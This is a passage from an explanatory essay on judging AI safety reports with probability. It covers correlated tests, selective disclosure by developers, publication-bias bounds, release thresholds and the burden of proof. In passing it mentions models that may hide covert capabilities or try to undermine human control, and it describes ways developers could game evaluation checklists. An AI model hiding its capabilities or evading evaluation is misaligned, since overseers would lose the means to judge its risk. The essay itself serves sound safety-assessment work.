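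A reader can also discount related evidence too much. Shao and colleagues gave language models three reports from each of two sources, along with how often each report was right and how closely reports from the same source were related. They then told the models to count each source only once. This instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when reports from the same source were exact copies, but made them worse when the reports' errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5's answers also got worse in the second case, because it followed the instruction perfectly. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.3 at 0.6. Counting only one of a developer's tests is therefore also a mistake, unless the tests are copies of each other.

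Items that look unrelated can still be dependent because one company decided how to present them all. Suppose the reader thinks the company is equally likely to be candid or selective. A candid company tests once, leaves out the record 20% of the time whatever it shows, and lets the reviewer run tests. A selective one tests up to five times, leaves out the record for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and gives the reviewer only its own documents. If the reader starts with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, the report would lower it to 1.1% if the company were certainly candid and raise it to 20.9% if it were certainly selective. Weighing the two cases properly gives 12.6%. A reader who instead averages the probabilities for each item and then multiplies gets 7.8%. This is too low because a selective company weakens all three items at once, while multiplying the averages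 assumes that each item is weakened independently.

Many safety reports also contain chains of argument, where dependence can have the opposite effect. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The part they examined had seven components that all had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Even if they are not independent, the seven doubts of 0.7% add up to at most a 4.9% chance that any component fails, so the conclusion is at least 95.1% likely.

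How claims depend on each other matters more when the doubts about each are larger. If eight claims all have to hold and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is 66% likely if they are independent, 60% likely in the worst case, and 95% likely if they are either all true or all false. For safeguards that back each other up, the worst case is that they all fail together. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they share a weakness. The claim about covert capabilities in Anthropic's August report may be such a shared weakness, and the first limitation the report lists is that this claim could be wrong.

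### A range when the selection rule is unknown

In the worked example, the reader guessed how the company chose what to publish. When little evidence supports that guess, a range of risk estimates is more truthful than a single figure, and the reader should say which assumption produces each end.

The worst case has no upper limit unless the reader sets one. If companies with safe models never left out a record of break-ins, a missing record would prove that a model was dangerous. The threshold models of silence suggest a sensible limit, because some companies have nothing to publish. If at least a quarter of companies with safe models would lack the record, it is at most four times as likely to be missing when the model is dangerous (100% against 25%). The reader can then assume that the pass and the review are no evidence of safety.

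| Assumption | Pass, dangerous against safe | Missing record | Reviewer's agreement, dangerous against safe | Belief in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 20% against 90% | Equally likely | 40% against 90% | 1.1% |
| Middle, independent reviewer | 67% against 100% | Twice as likely if dangerous | 40% against 90% | 6.2% |
| Middle, reviewer used company documents | 67% against 100% | Twice as likely if dangerous | 80% against 90% | 11.7% |
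| Least favourable | Equally likely | Four times as likely if dangerous | Equally likely | 31% |

The reader could report this as "about 6%, or 12% if the reviewer relied on the company's files, with 1% and 31% as the extremes, all from a starting point of 10%". The extremes aren't a confidence interval, because the calculation doesn't estimate how often the truth falls between them. A different starting point would change every row.

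When a company publishes many scores from one test, statisticians have a more exact way to find the worst case. Copas and Jackson showed in 2004 how far unpublished studies could bias an average, given only how many there are. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, extend the approach, because the original assumes that precise studies are at least as likely to appear as imprecise ones, and some common selection rules break that assumption. If all the scores are equally precise, the original limit is

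largest bias = standard deviation of a single score × φ(*z*) ÷ *p*

where *p* is the share of scores that the company published, *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with that share above it, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. This is the bias that results if the company published exactly its best scores.

Suppose a company publishes ten runs, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it withheld another ten, the published average is at most about 8 points too high. If it withheld 30, the limit is about 13 points. A reader who doesn't know how many runs are missing can instead calculate how many would have to be missing to change the conclusion. If the published average is 10 points better than the danger threshold, the company would have had to withhold about 17 runs for the true average to be on the dangerous side. It is much easier to judge whether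 the company could plausibly have withheld that many than to judge its whole selection rule.

### Belief and decision

A belief of 6% in danger doesn't settle whether anyone should release, buy or ban the model. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm to expect from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit of releasing a safe one. If the only choice is between releasing and withholding, release is better when

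*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

If the harm is four times the benefit, the acceptable probability is 20%, as for the regulator in the earlier example who wanted to be 80% sure of safety. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, it is about 0.1%. A dangerous model won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, so *L* has to be weighted by the chance that it does. If a dangerous model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster whose harm is 100,000 times the benefit, the ratio is also 1,000.

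At 6.2%, the invented company's model is worth releasing only if the expected harm is less than about 15 times the benefit, and at 11.7%, less than about 8 times. Even the most favourable reading, 1.1%, doesn't justify release if the ratio is above about 90. Someone who thinks the ratio is 1,000 to 1 can therefore reject the report as grounds for release without deciding which row of the table is right.

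"We found no evidence of danger" often falls short for the same reason. Suppose a search would find the danger in 80% of dangerous models and would never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, a reader who started out thinking the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate to 2.2%, which is still more than 20 times the acceptable 0.1%. A single search would have to catch about 99.1% of dangerous models to reach 0.1%. Passing four independent tests would also be enough if dangerous models pass each test 20% of the time and safe models pass 90% of the time. But if the tests have a correlation of 0.5, they never provide more evidence than two independent tests, so as a rough guide no number of passes would bring the estimate below about 0.5%.

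Tests of the most capable models fall far short of this standard. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the model's abilities, and couldn't find one. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on earlier trends, mistakes it saw the model make, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. This evidence supports "probably not dangerous", but the tests alone could not support a claim that needed 99.9% confidence.

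In other industries, standards say how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. They found no equivalent for the most advanced AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

People disagree about *p*, *L* and *B*, so a burden of proof is needed to determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one rule allows a release only if the developer shows that the probability of danger is below 1%, and another lets the government block a release only if it shows that the probability is above 50%. Estimates for the invented model run from 1.1% to 31%, so the first rule keeps it off the market and the second allows it, whichever estimate is used.

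*Taking control* (2023) argues that developers should bear the burden of proving safety, as society commonly requires for other dangerous experiments. It objects that company policies built around tests for dangerous abilities "reverse the burden of proof", because they let development continue until somebody detects a danger. *Affirmative safety* (2024), from groups at UC Berkeley and in Canada, draws on nuclear safety and other high-risk fields. It proposes that regulators set risk thresholds and developers show that they stay below them. The evidence could include a company's information security and emergency plans as well as technical tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that governments would need enough expertise to check what companies submit, and that such a rule could encourage companies to release models in phases.

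The theory of disclosure also supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, who has the evidence or could produce it more easily than anyone else. A developer that bears the burden can't release a system by staying silent, as it could if the government had to prove the risk.

The main counterargument is that nobody yet knows how to meet the burden of proving safety. *Taking control* concedes that experts don't know how to show affirmative safety, and Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A duty to prove safety could then amount to a ban, and the public would lose the benefits of models that were safe. It could also favour companies that are good at paperwork, and give officials a pretext for blocking a company they dislike. If the government has to prove danger instead, it must at least give reasons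 that a court can examine. Anthropic's leaked draft bill leaned toward putting the burden on the government. By Mowshowitz's account, Nathan Calvin complained that it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model.

The strength of these arguments depends on the harm. If it is limited and reversible, society can release the model, watch what happens and correct mistakes, so it is reasonable to make the government show a problem first. That approach fails for a catastrophe, because the first proof of a problem might be the catastrophe itself. The case for making the developer prove safety is stronger there, even if the developer can't do so yet. The difficulty of proving safety doesn't make a model safer, but it is a good reason to fund better tests and to require this proof only where the possible harm is extreme.

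### Objections to the method

Barrett and colleagues tried to put probabilities on parts of a safety case. They concluded that the attempt improves the case because it makes people state their doubts and see which matter most. One complaint is that invented numbers give false precision, and the researchers did find it hard to get credible ones. They had language models play a panel of experts so that others could reproduce the estimates, though reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

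The complaint is right about the decimal places, and nobody should quote 6.2% without the guesses behind it. But readers who avoid numbers are still making guesses. Someone who overlooks the missing record is treating its absence as equally likely whether the model is safe or dangerous, and someone impressed by the reviewer is assuming that the reviewer would have objected to a dangerous model. Writing these assumptions down lets other people dispute them. How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. If the highest acceptable probability is 0.1%, every row of the table leads to the same answer. If it is 10%, the rows lead to different answers, and the reader should say that the report doesn't settle the question.

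Another objection is that a suspicious enough reader can dismiss any report. If readers assume that every passed test was rigged, developers have no reason to publish passing results. Suspicion can also fall hardest on companies that don't deserve it, like the honest senders with little data in Gao's model.

Bayes' rule limits suspicion, because if an omission raises a reader's belief that there is danger, publication must lower it on average. In the example, a missing record on its own would raise the reader's belief from 10% to 18%, and a published record would lower it to 6.9% on average. The company leaves out the record 27.5% of the time, so the weighted average of the two results is the original 10%. A reader who grows more suspicious whether or not the company publishes has made an arithmetic mistake. Readers can guard against this by saying in advance what would reassure them, such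 as proof that the company ran the test only once.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers can learn the method and write reports that satisfy it. A company that knows readers look for a record of break-ins can include a short, uninformative one. It can practise on a near-copy of a test and then truthfully report a single attempt on the real test. It can also choose a reviewer who is likely to agree with it.

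If developers respond to readers' checklists by running tests they would have skipped and letting reviewers into their systems, readers get better evidence whatever the motive. But items that are easy to imitate become less informative. Suppose that at first 80% of companies with safe models and 30% of those with dangerous ones include a record of break-ins. Its presence then favours "safe" by 2.7 to 1. Once everyone knows that readers look for it, the figures rise to 95% and 85%, and its presence favours "safe" by only 1.1 to 1. Its absence still favours "dangerous" by 3 to 1, down from 3.5 to 1, so a well-known checklist can help readers spot bad reports even when it barely helps them identify good ones.

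Readers should give a type of disclosure less credit as it becomes standard, and give more credit to evidence a developer with a dangerous model would struggle to produce. A regulator or reviewer can also ask for evidence the company couldn't have prepared, such as the full log of a test run chosen at random after testing has finished.
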